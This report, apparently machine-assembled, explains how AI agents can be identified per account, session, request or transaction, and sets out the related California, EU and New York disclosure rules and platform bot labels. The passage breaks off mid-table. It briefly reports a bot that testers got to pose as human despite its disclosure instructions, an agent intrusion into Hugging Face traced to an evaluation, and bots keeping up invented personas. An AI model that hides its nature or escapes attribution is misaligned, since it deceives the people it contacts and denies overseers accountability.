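# Identifying AI agents per account, per session or per individual action

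## Accounts, sessions, requests and transactions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions online, such as browsing, sending messages or buying, with little step-by-step human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that companies released many more agents in 2025. Its companion report on agents lists "traceable identity" as one of ten principles of risk management, meaning that people should be able to find out which agent took a given action, for whom and with what permission.

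Agents are usually identified with an identifier, which the digital identity *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a piece of data that belongs to exactly one entity in its context. The entity may be an individual, a device or a session, and the designer chooses which to identify. For an agent acting online, the four main candidates are its account, its session, each request it sends and each transaction it carries out. The level of identification is the unit that carries the identifier.

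### One booking, four levels

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a train and a hotel. The agent uses one account on a travel site, which may be the traveller's own or one opened for the agent. It logs in once, stays for 12 minutes and sends the site 180 requests. A request is one message in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, and it typically fetches a page or submits a form. The agent also writes two messages to a hotel clerk and finally pays 240 euros.

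An account identifier lasts as long as the account does, so it covers this booking and every other one made through the account. A session identifier expires when the visit ends. The site treats the 12 minutes as a single visit because the agent's software keeps sending a cookie or token, a small piece of data that the site issued at login. With request-level identification, each of the 180 messages carries its own identifier.

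A transaction is an action with consequences of its own, such as a payment, a contract or a published post. The 240-euro payment is clearly one, even though it may take four or five requests (load the checkout page, submit the card details, confirm, fetch the receipt). The messages to the clerk are harder to classify, because asking the clerk to hold the room until midnight might create a commitment, while asking about breakfast does not.

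People who propose to identify agents "per individual action" may therefore mean per request or per transaction. A site that checks a mark on every request can establish that all 180 came from the same company's software, but it has no evidence that the traveller agreed to spend 240 euros. A bank that receives a signed approval for 240 euros can rely on that sum without knowing what else the agent did on the site. A law that required identification of "each action" would need to specify whether that meant each request or each transaction.

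The levels do not nest as neatly as they do in the booking example. One agent may use several devices, sessions and network connections at once, as *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) observes, and it ought to remain recognisable when its session changes. If the connection drops in the seventh minute and the agent logs in again, the booking has two session identifiers but still only one account identifier. Other agents are too short-lived for an account. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, software now creates, clones and destroys agents for single tasks so quickly that lasting credentials become impractical. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Chan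 (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, had already chosen the narrower unit, a single instance such as one chat session.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists three decisions in designing an identifier: which of an agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and how specific it is. Choosing a level mostly settles the first but leaves the other two open. An identifier on the payment could be visible to the bank alone or to the hotel as well, and it could point to this particular agent or show only that some agent took part.

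Even "this particular agent" is ambiguous. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, which thousands of agents may share; the configured agent, with its instructions and tools; the running process on a particular machine; and the authority a person has delegated. The answer to "which agent booked the hotel?" depends on which of these is meant.

### Who is involved, and what they want to know

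Five parties have a stake in the booking.

| Party | In the booking | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, on whose behalf the agent acts | The traveller | What the agent did in their name, and whether it kept to its instructions |
| Agent operator, who runs the agent and controls its keys | The company offering the booking agent | Whether anybody else is passing as its agent |
| Model developer | The company that trained the underlying model | Whether a customer is putting the model to harmful use |
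| Site | The travel site | Whether to let this visitor in, and whom to block or bill if something goes wrong |
| Human counterpart | The hotel clerk | Whether a person or a machine is writing |

One party can fill several of these roles. An AI company may run an agent on its own model, and a traveller who runs open-source agent software on a laptop is both principal and operator. Sources also use different terms. Chan and colleagues call this table's "agent operator" the "deployer", while *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for whoever builds the agent and holds the account with the company hosting the model. Anyone comparing a statute with a technical standard has to check which of these parties the duty falls on.

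No party sees everything. The agent operator can in principle see all that goes into and comes out of the agent, while the travel site sees only the part that concerns its own service. According to Chocron and colleagues, the company hosting the model has logs of the model calls and the account behind them, but can't see what the agent then does in the outside world. In the booking example, the site has a record of 180 requests, the model host has the text that led to them, and the clerk has two messages. Nothing in the site's or the host's records links one to the other. If the booking turns out to be a fraud, an investigator starts with the evidence from the clerk and the site, and may not know whom to investigate or, as Chan adds, whom to contact to have the system shut down.

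### Tokens, signatures and replay

Most identifiers that come with proof rest on one of two devices, and both have a characteristic weakness.

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, without proof that the holder possesses a secret key (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the specification for its use on the web). In the booking, the site issues a token once the agent has logged in, and the agent's software attaches it to all 180 requests. The usual session cookie is also a bearer token. These tokens exist for convenience. According to NIST's *Session Management* guideline, people who had to present their full credentials repeatedly would find workarounds that defeat the purpose. However, a thief who copies the token, from a log file for instance, can send requests that the site cannot distinguish from the agent's own. Jones and Hardt therefore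 require encryption in transit.

A digital signature avoids handing the secret over. The agent operator keeps a private key, which is in effect a very long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The operator's software computes a string, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If somebody changes 240 euros to 2,400, the check fails. Because the private key never travels with the message, a person who intercepts the traffic cannot sign anything new.

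Replay is the reuse of a captured valid credential or signature to pass as its owner. NIST notes that digital signatures protect authenticity and integrity but do not protect against replay. If an attacker captures the agent's signed payment instruction and submits it a second time, the signature is still valid, and the traveller has paid twice, 480 euros in total. The standard remedy is to sign the time and a nonce, a value that never repeats under the same key, along with the message. The site then refuses messages that are too old or whose nonce it has already seen. Replay of a bearer token is worse, because the thief can attach the token to requests the agent never made, while a captured signature only lets the thief repeat what the owner signed.

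### Four jobs for an identifier

Identifying an AI agent can serve at least four purposes, and an identifier that serves one well may not serve the others at all. Disclosure tells someone that they are dealing with an AI agent, with or without proof. Authentication proves that a claimed identity is real. Authorisation establishes that the agent is allowed to do a particular thing, and attribution establishes afterwards which agent, operator or principal was behind an action. Booth and colleagues similarly treat identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing as separate questions.

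Disclosure without authentication is common. The agent can open its message to the clerk with "I am an AI assistant writing for a guest", the kind of notice that disclosure laws require, but the clerk cannot check it. The user-agent string, the text in which a web client names itself, is also unreliable because any client can write anything in it. NIST's *Glossary* for identity proofing calls such information a "claimed identity", meaning a declaration that nobody has yet verified.

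If the traveller gives the agent a password, the site's login check succeeds. In NIST's terms, authentication is proof that someone possesses and controls the credentials bound to an account, and the agent does. The site then treats the agent as the traveller, and the clerk who reads two messages under the traveller's name assumes that a person wrote them. Identity guidelines of this kind are written for human users, and NIST's define a "subject" as a natural person.

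A proven identity also doesn't settle what the agent may do. Suppose the operator's software signs all 180 requests, as the draft standard Web Bot Auth provides, and the traveller had set a limit of 200 euros. Every signature would be genuine, but the payment of 240 euros would still exceed the agent's authority. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this problem to the models, which can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a verified identity leaves the agent's later behaviour uncertain. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that a bad actor with their own signing key can also sign a false statement of intent, and the signature will pass every check.

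OAuth, the common standard for letting an application act for a user without the user's password, authorises an agent but does not tie that authorisation to a specific session, according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026). Unless the site keeps sessions separate, an agent could replay a call that the traveller approved in an earlier visit. A token may also stay valid long after the visit ends, and NIST forbids sites to treat a valid token alone as a sign that the user is present.

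Shared credentials make it harder to attribute actions to individual agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to another company's service. If ten booking agents use one key, the travel site can authenticate all of them but cannot tell which one made the payment.

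A 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a larger-scale example of failed attribution. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the attacking agent had done, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. Nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to find the company responsible, so it was not clear that the evaluation had produced the attack until the two investigations connected.

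### Three criteria for comparing the levels

Most lawmakers first want an identifier to provide accountability. NIST has collected several definitions of accountability. Most require that people can trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity, but one requires that they can trace activities to individuals who may then be held responsible. A signing key satisfies the more common definition, because all 180 requests can be traced to one key. Someone must still connect the key to a company, and the company to a traveller, before anyone can be held responsible for the booking. From here on, accountability means how reliably a person affected by an action can trace it to a principal or operator who has to answer for it. This depends on how detailed the record is as well as on the link to a person. An account in the traveller's name identifies the traveller but doesn't show whether the traveller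 or the agent pressed "pay".

Resistance to spoofing means how hard it is to pass as somebody else at a given level, whether by inventing, stealing or replaying an identifier. *Towards an Agent-First Web* says that signing makes impersonation considerably harder, but that a stolen key still works until its owner revokes it. It compares this to email, where sender-verification standards reduced certain kinds of abuse but spam and phishing continued by other routes. How much a thief gains also matters. A stolen account password can open every later booking until someone changes it, a stolen session token works for whatever remains of the 12 minutes, and a replayed payment instruction produces one more payment.

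Overhead is the computing, delay, human attention and engineering work (issuing and replacing keys) that an identifier requires, plus the privacy lost by using it. These grow at very different rates as the level becomes finer. If a check takes a computer one millisecond, moving it from the login to every request raises the total for the booking from one millisecond to 180, which nobody would notice. If the check is a person clicking "approve", that person would have to click every four seconds for 12 minutes. Privacy is included because, as Chan and colleagues argue, once agents stand in for people across many activities, information about the agents amounts to information about the people. They would scale the amount of information with the risk of the activity. Chan considers identifiers most warranted where an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people, which in the booking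 means the payment and the two messages to the clerk.

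## What disclosure laws require, and at which moment

Some disclosure laws protect people by requiring that someone like the hotel clerk learn that a machine is writing. Others protect sites by requiring software to identify itself to the website it visits. These aims lead to different levels of identification, and a booking agent that meets one duty can still breach the other. Most of the laws accept a statement without a digital signature or other proof, so a clerk or site that wants authentication has to arrange it separately.

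### California's 2018 bot law and the shared account

California's rule applies to the account. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California while intending to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the person using the bot also aims to deceive the other about the content of the message in order to prompt a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot escapes liability. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, but the law, which took effect in July 2019, doesn't specify when it must be made.

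Under the preceding section of the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), an online account is a bot if it is automated and "all or substantially all" of its activity is "not the result of a person". Whether an account is a bot therefore depends on all of its activity, including any before the agent's visit.

An account that the traveller opens for the agent alone easily fits this definition, but a shared account is harder to classify. Suppose the traveller books nine trips by hand through their own account and lets the agent book the tenth. If a court counts bookings, the agent is responsible for 10% of the activity. If it counts requests, and each manual booking took 20 while the agent's took 180, the agent's share is half, because the nine manual bookings also total 180. The statute does not specify which count to use. Neither share is close to "substantially all", so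 this account is probably not a bot, but its classification would be open to dispute if the traveller handed over nearly every booking. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, noted soon after the law passed that the meaning of "substantially all" was unsettled, and gave a semi-automated customer-service account as an example.

It also found the phrase "the result of a person" unclear, and agents make it harder to apply. A better test is who carried out the individual actions, which for the booking was the agent. If the traveller's request were enough to make the booking the result of a person, the law would cover nothing, because a person sets every bot running.

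The law thus treats the same message to the clerk differently depending on the account behind it, although the clerk cannot see the account's history in either case. Even when the agent has its own account, the law will seldom apply to an ordinary booking, because an agent that asks for a late check-in without mentioning that it is an AI is not obviously trying to deceive anyone about the content of the request. The statute also specifies no penalty, as ABTL noted.

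### AB 410 and AB 1609

Assembly Member Wilson's AB 410 would have closed most of these gaps. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that it was proposed because the 2018 law dealt with deceptive selling and campaigning, while chatbots that converse like people now appear in many other settings. The analysis cites a study of 1,000 participants, most of whom could not tell human social media posts from a bot's.

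As amended, the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025) dropped the requirement of an intent to mislead. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about being a bot. An earlier draft placed these duties on the bot itself, but the committee moved them to the person using it. In the booking, that might be the traveller, the company offering the agent, or both.

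The bill also changed the unit by covering an automated account *or application* that a reasonable person could take for a human being. Sharing an account would then no longer matter, because the agent is an application and all of its messages come from AI, whoever else uses the account. The penalty was 1,000 dollars per violation. Because the duty was owed to each person the bot contacted, failing to inform one clerk would most naturally count as one violation. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025 and it did not become law.

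A narrower bill became law on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). It covers customer service chatbots used by businesses with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. These businesses may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The notice must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a voice bot has to speak it. The law does not specify when the notice must appear. A public prosecutor can seek up to 5,000 dollars for the first violation and up to 10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue.

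In the booking, AB 1609 works in the opposite direction from AB 410. If the travel site is large enough, its chatbot must disclose itself to a customer living in California, but the law places no duty on the traveller's agent. A traveller who sends an agent to talk to that chatbot may never see the notice.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design the system so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. This duty also covers open-source agents. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. In the booking, the provider is the company offering the agent, even if its offices are outside the EU. The traveller has no duty under this paragraph, and neither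 does the company that trained the model, unless it also offers the agent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50 of the AI Act. Under paragraph 30, the disclosure duty applies when an AI system is intended to interact directly with a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. The Commission excludes backend calls between AI systems, including agents, if the output is not meant to reach a person. Its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes a broader exclusion, covering any system that works only in the background or has no direct contact with people.

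On this reading, nearly all of the 180 requests fall outside Article 50(1), because the travel site's server answers them and nobody reads them. The article does cover the two messages to the clerk, unless the hotel uses its own AI system to answer enquiries and no employee is meant to see the exchange.

An agent often has no way to detect whether a clerk or a machine will read its message, and its provider has even less information. Under paragraph 31, a provider that cannot tell in advance should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The booking company can comply most simply by putting the notice in the agent's first message to every hotel.

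The Commission wants the provider to build disclosure into the agent's architecture as well as its instructions, and there is some evidence that instructions alone are weak. In a 2024 *WIRED* test recounted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, testers easily got a Bland AI customer-service bot to pose as a human, even though it had instructions to disclose that it was an AI. A booking company can avoid this failure by having ordinary software add the notice to each opening message, so the model can't leave it out.

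#### Naming the principal

Paragraph 31 goes further than any of the Californian texts. It requires agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. A notice such as "I am an AI agent writing for Ms Keller, who has a reservation for Friday" would do both. The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated the authority and who is responsible for the consequences.

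This second duty has a weaker legal basis. Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission calls its guidelines non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. A company could therefore disclose the AI, leave out the principal, and argue that it had complied with the Act. When an agent books a room, naming the guest reveals nothing extra, since the hotel needs the name anyway. But if an agent only asks 30 hotels for their prices, naming the principal reveals that person's travel plans to 29 businesses that will not host them.

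#### When the notice is due

Article 50(5) requires all Article 50 disclosures to be clear, set apart from the surrounding content, and given no later than a person's first contact with the system or its output. The European Commission explains in paragraph 143 that "first" applies to each person separately. If a day clerk reads the first message and a night clerk reads the second, the night clerk should get a notice too. The agent may not know that the shift has changed, so a cautious provider would put the notice in both messages.

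The same paragraph calls for a notice at least once at the start of an interactive session. Here the session is the one the clerk experiences, which may not match the one the travel site records. The site's session lasts 12 minutes, but the clerk may reply in the same conversation six hours later, after the site's cookie has expired. A company that triggers its notice at login will notify the site's server on time but may never notify the clerk.

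The guidelines say agents should disclose themselves to the people instructing them, here the traveller, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorising, reporting and validating. In the booking, the most obvious key step is when the agent asks the traveller to approve 240 euros. The agent should also give notice when it relies on the output of another AI system, such as a price comparison from a second agent. The European rules come close to transaction-level disclosure only here, and this benefits the traveller. The hotel receives no separate notice with the payment.

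One prominent notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases, according to paragraph 40. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is, or when the exchange suggests they are confused about this.

#### What counts as a notice

The guidelines do not require a particular form of disclosure. They give the example of an email from an agent with an AI label at the top, and they mention credentials that let an agent verifiably disclose its identity where feasible. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a machine-readable mark that people cannot perceive where the interaction takes place. The guidelines also rule out vague words such as "assistant", so the booking agent could not identify itself only as "your travel assistant".

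Providers may skip the notice when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, so an AI agent's fluent email about a late check-in would not qualify.

#### Marks on content, and why a web request needs none

Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The two messages to the clerk are generated text that a person will read, so they need this mark as well as the visible notice. The European Commission applies the marking duty to each output, so the booking company can't rely on the notice in the first message to cover the second. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to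 comply.

Until the guidelines appeared, it was unclear whether the duty also covers an agent's actions. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argued that it probably did. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among its outputs, and a purchase is such a decision. Many agent actions also take the form of text. Marking agents' actions would serve the article's purpose, because people may mistake an agent's likes and shares on social media for human opinion. It would also be easy, since a provider could add one line of metadata to a web request, though Chan conceded that a user could delete the line just as easily.

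The Commission, however, decided in paragraph 63 that a web request or browser action needs no mark if people are not meant to perceive it directly. The 180 requests therefore need neither the notice nor the mark under European law.

This result is sensible for the booking, since marking a page fetch would inform nobody. It is less convincing for Chan's main example, the like. Nobody sees the web request behind a like, but people see the count go up and are influenced by it. The duty does not cover likes because they are not audio, images, video or text, so sites that want to separate agents' likes from people's will have to get that information another way.

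Providers that break these rules risk a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Because the maximum fine depends on the provider's size, the number of uninformed clerks matters less than it would under a fixed fine per violation.

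### Reminders in companion-chatbot laws

Laws that require more than a single notice mainly cover companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. New York's 2025 companion law requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. California's SB 243, from the same year, requires a reminder every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. Both laws work at the session level, with reminders based on elapsed time. Even if they covered booking agents, a 12-minute booking would end before the first reminder was due.

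A newer New York law sets no interval and bans companion chatbots from pretending to be human with users under 18 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026. It prohibits a dozen chatbot features for these users from 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general can sue for damages, a shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Providers also have to verify users' ages and delete the age data afterwards. A session alone does not contain a user's age, so a company that does not want to repeat the check at every visit will attach the result to an account.

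The evidence on whether reminders work is mostly indirect. The Commission's guidelines recommend periodic reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice, companion chatbots and cases where people need to keep control over an agent's actions. The same passage warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often, but it doesn't measure this effect or the benefit of reminders. Chan compares AI notices to security warnings in web browsers, which users often click past. If people treat AI notices the same way, later reminders do little. That is a reason to tie reminders to important events, such as an imminent payment, as the Commission's "key steps" roughly do.

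### Laws that protect sites

The operator of a travel site wants to know which visitors are agents and what they are doing there, and a notice in a message to the clerk doesn't provide that. Two American bills from 2026 address this need. Both cover crawlers that collect content for AI companies as well as agents like the one in the booking.

The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, a US House bill from Representative Laurel Lee of Florida, defines a bot as any software that accesses a website and expressly includes AI agents. A bot is a "stealth bot" if it accesses a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose, in particular if it lacks a valid and accurate user-agent string or does not state its purpose when it requests access. The bill would prohibit deploying a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation.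 It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI service.

A web client sends its user-agent string with every request, so the bill implies identification at the request level. The booking agent would not automatically violate the bill by failing to identify itself. Its 180 requests place no technical burden on any travel site. A site could more easily allege a burden on its "commercial operation", for instance if it loses advertising income when agents replace human visitors. If the agent's software sent an ordinary browser's user-agent string to pass as the traveller, the ban on disguise would apply without proof of burden.

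#### One violation or 180?

The penalty is up to 53,000 dollars "for each violation", adjusted yearly for inflation, but the bill does not define a violation. The maximum for the undisclosed booking of a hotel room and a train ticket is 53,000 dollars if the booking counts as one violation, or 9.54 million dollars if each of its 180 requests does.

The first prohibition makes it a violation to "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot. This wording favours the lower figure, because the company deployed its agent once, or at most once for this booking. An enforcer who wanted the higher figure would cite the definition of a stealth bot, which requires disclosure when the bot requests access, and the agent requested access 180 times. The second prohibition is a stronger basis for the higher figure, because it forbids misrepresenting the bot, and every request with a false user-agent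 string repeats the misrepresentation. Counting visits would be a compromise, but a dropped connection would then turn one booking into two violations.

The bill gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the law alongside the states, no power to issue regulations, so the courts would have to decide how to count violations. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court counted each of almost 18 million mailed items as a separate violation of an FTC order, but upheld a total penalty of only 1.75 million dollars, about ten cents an item. The 53,000 dollars is likewise a maximum, so a court could count 180 violations and still award a modest sum. A company would still have difficulty estimating its risk in advance. Congress could remove the uncertainty with one sentence defining a violation as one visit, one day or one deployment.

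The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment. It lapses if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

#### New York's crawler bill

The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) specifies the disclosure more precisely but covers fewer sites, protecting only news sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York. Crawlers, which again include AI agents, must state the software product, its version and the company behind it in their user-agent string. They must also disclose every purpose for which the content could be used, no later than when they request access. An operator violates the act by deploying an undisclosed crawler in a way that burdens the news source or causes it economic harm.

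The bill does not cover the booking, because the travel site is not a news source, but it does cover the agent's visit if it first reads a newspaper's review of the hotel. The purpose requirement would be awkward for such an agent because "to answer a user's question" is true, but the company may also keep the text to improve its product, and the bill requires disclosure of all possible uses.

The attorney general could seek up to 15,000 dollars per day for each violation. A day is a clearer unit than the federal bill's, though "each violation" leaves some of the same doubt. The bill, like the first federal prohibition, forbids the deployment, and if the deployment is the violation, the maximum for one review read on one day is 15,000 dollars. A news publisher could also obtain a subpoena before filing a lawsuit, requiring an internet provider to hand over what it knows about an alleged violator's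 identity. The subpoena would help because a crawler that breaks the rule will probably not have left its operator's name.

At last report, the bill was awaiting a decision by Governor Hochul. The Assembly passed it on 5 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026). Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) reported that, despite the headline, the bill still needed Hochul's approval. The law firm Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) expected no decision before the November election. City & State (2024) explained, for an earlier bill, that a governor who has not acted by the end of the year has 30 days to decide, and inaction then amounts to a veto. If Hochul signs on 31 December 2026,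 the act takes effect 90 days later, on 31 March 2027.

Senator Mark Warner's bill instead uses a registry of agents. A registry entry exists before the agent's first visit and remains after each visit ends, so it is a form of account-level identification, whereas the two crawler measures depend on what the software sends with each request.

### The rules applied to the booking

The table's "conversation" is an exchange between an agent and one particular person. It resembles a session but can outlast the site's own.

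| Rule and status | Who must learn what | When | Level implied | In the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law, in force since 2019 | The person contacted: that this is a bot | No set moment | Account | Applies only if the agent has its own account and someone uses it to deceive a clerk in California |
| AB 410, did not pass | Anyone the bot contacts: that it is a bot | First communication, and when asked | Conversation | Notice in the first message to the clerk |
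| AB 1609, enacted September 2026 | California customers of very large businesses: that the chatbot is not human | No set moment | Conversation | Binds the travel site's chatbot, not the traveller's agent |
| EU Article 50(1), applicable since August 2026 | People the system interacts with: that it is AI and, under the guidelines, for whom it acts | First interaction with each person; for the traveller also at key steps | Conversation; transaction for the traveller | Notice to each clerk, and to the traveller when approving 240 euros |
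| EU Article 50(2), applicable since August 2026 | Anyone who checks the content: that AI generated it | With each output | Single message | Machine-readable mark on both messages, none on the 180 requests |
| Companion laws of 2025, New York and California | Users in New York, known minors in California: that the chatbot is not human | Every three hours; in New York also at the start | Session | Do not apply |
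| H.R. 9915, a bill | The site: the bot's identity and purpose | When the bot requests access | Request | Applies if the undisclosed agent burdens the site or poses as a human |
| New York crawler bill, awaiting the governor in June 2026 | News sites: product, version, company and purposes | At or before access | Request | Applies only if the agent also reads a news site |

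## Labelling and registering the agent's account

Before the booking agent sends its first request, someone has to decide which account it will use. The agent can use the traveller's account, its own account linked to the traveller, or a single service account shared by all the operator's agents. The choice determines what the travel site logs, and so where an investigation can start if the booking goes wrong.

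### Borrowed, separate and shared accounts

Borrowing the traveller's account takes the least work. The agent's software logs in with the traveller's password, and the site records all 180 requests under the traveller's name. Only circumstantial signs, such as a request every four seconds or a network address in a data centre, distinguish these requests from ones the traveller makes by hand. With OAuth, the traveller approves the agent's software on the site's own page, and the site issues that software a token. The site can then log each request as "traveller, through the booking company's app", which separates the agent's work from the traveller's unless the traveller also books by hand in that app.

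A separate account takes more steps to set up. The operator opens an account for the agent and names the traveller as its principal. The site asks the traveller to confirm the link through their own account, because otherwise anyone could open an account and name a stranger as its principal. Once the traveller agrees, the site stores the link and issues the agent its own credential. The site then logs every request under the agent's account and can look up the person behind it.

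With a shared service account, the operator's name appears on the 180 requests and on those of all its other customers. The traveller's name appears only in the booking form, where the operator's software entered it, and the site cannot verify it. A hotel with a complaint has to go through the operator, which may not have recorded which customer was behind each request. This arrangement is common. Otsuka and colleagues report that nearly half of organisations use shared API keys, which have the same effect.

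| Account the agent uses | Name in the site's log | What the log leaves open | Who loses access if the site blocks the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's own | Traveller | Whether the traveller or the agent acted, unless the site logs the app | The traveller, including for manual bookings |
| Agent's own, linked to the traveller | Agent, with the traveller on file | Which running copy of the agent acted | The agent alone |
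| Operator's shared account | Operator | Which customer the agent acted for | All of the operator's customers |

### Who applies the label on four platforms

X, Discord, Reddit and Bluesky all have explicit rules on automated accounts, but each divides the work of labelling and registering them differently between the platform and the bot's owner.

Discord identifies an account as automated when a developer creates it. It has a separate type of account for automation, which logs in with a token instead of a name and password. The bot accounts described in X's developer documentation also have no password and act only through a bearer token. They carry the label "Automated by @owner", which points to the X account that owns the software. They seem to be the business chatbot accounts that X launched in August 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*.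 Their tokens let them read posts and exchange direct messages, but not publish posts.

Bots that do publish on X come under an older system. X's developer guidelines require owners to switch on an "Automated" label, name the operator in the profile and link the bot to a human-managed account. According to X's *About automated account labels*, setting the label also links the bot to that account, so readers can see who manages it. Yet X elsewhere lists the same label among those it applies itself, and describes it as still in testing. Readers cannot conclude much from a missing label while the rules are this unsettled.

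On Reddit, developers register their automated accounts to receive an [App] label. Reddit used to label only the content that such apps posted, but since 31 March 2026 the label has also appeared on account profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). In March 2026, Bluesky added a label that owners apply themselves and that appears on both profile and posts (Bluesky Directory, *Issue 70*, 2026). The developer runs a short function once and the label stays. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, a tutorial for the protocol on which Bluesky runs, describes labelling as a best practice, but Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* of September 2025 do not require owners to label bots.

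### Who checks

Most checks apply to owners who have already identified themselves. X's *Developer Policy* requires developers to describe their planned use and get approval before using the API, the interface programs use to access the service. X also requires written approval for bots that reply with AI-generated text, and reserves the right to audit developers once a year.

Platforms rely on suspicion to find undeclared agent accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reported in October that X was testing whether people run suspect profiles. Reddit asks accounts to prove that a human is present if they post unusually fast or show other technical signs of automation, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026).

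The blogger astral100 recounts that a Bluesky user asked three undisclosed bots to add the voluntary label. One complied within hours, another went on posting about 142 replies a day without it, and the third kept up an invented persona with more than 5,000 followers. Three cases are too few to show the general rate of compliance, but they fit the expectation that an owner who profits from a bot passing as human has a reason not to apply the label.

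### Accounts that a person and an agent both use

Mixed accounts fit these schemes badly, and Discord forbids them. It may terminate an automated user account, which it calls a "self-bot", and its *Community Guidelines* require every user account to belong to a human.

X allows apps to act through a user's account, but its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require the app to describe the automated actions it will take and obtain the user's express consent. Approval through OAuth is not enough. The app must stop when the user asks, and ask for consent again if its purpose changes substantially. Users remain responsible for whatever the app does in their name. The app must also work through the API, because X may permanently suspend accounts whose software operates the website directly. An agent that clicks through web pages in a browser therefore puts its user's account at risk of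 permanent suspension.

It is unclear whether a mixed account on X needs the "Automated" label. X defines automated accounts as those that perform programmed actions through the API, which could include a person's account whose agent replies once a week. But X also explains the label as a sign that no human runs the account, which would be false in this case. Reddit's label raises the same problem. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that users who see it know they are dealing with "a machine, not a person", as Social Media Today reported. California's "substantially all" test has this problem too, but with legal consequences.

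When X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026, one user quoted in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) welcomed the move but complained of automated replies from accounts that automate only occasionally. In November X began testing a tool that detects and tags single posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). Tagging posts suits these mixed accounts better than labelling the whole account, but it doesn't show who published the text, since a person can paste in a paragraph that AI wrote and an agent can repost a human's.

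A developer group on Bluesky's network, voyager.studio, proposes a more detailed declaration in which each account publishes one record of its level of automation (human, assisted, collaborative or automated) and the party responsible for it. Readers could then see that an account mixes human and automated activity, but they still could not tell who wrote a particular post.

| Platform | Who marks the account | Check on declared bots | Mixed accounts |
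|---|---|---|---|
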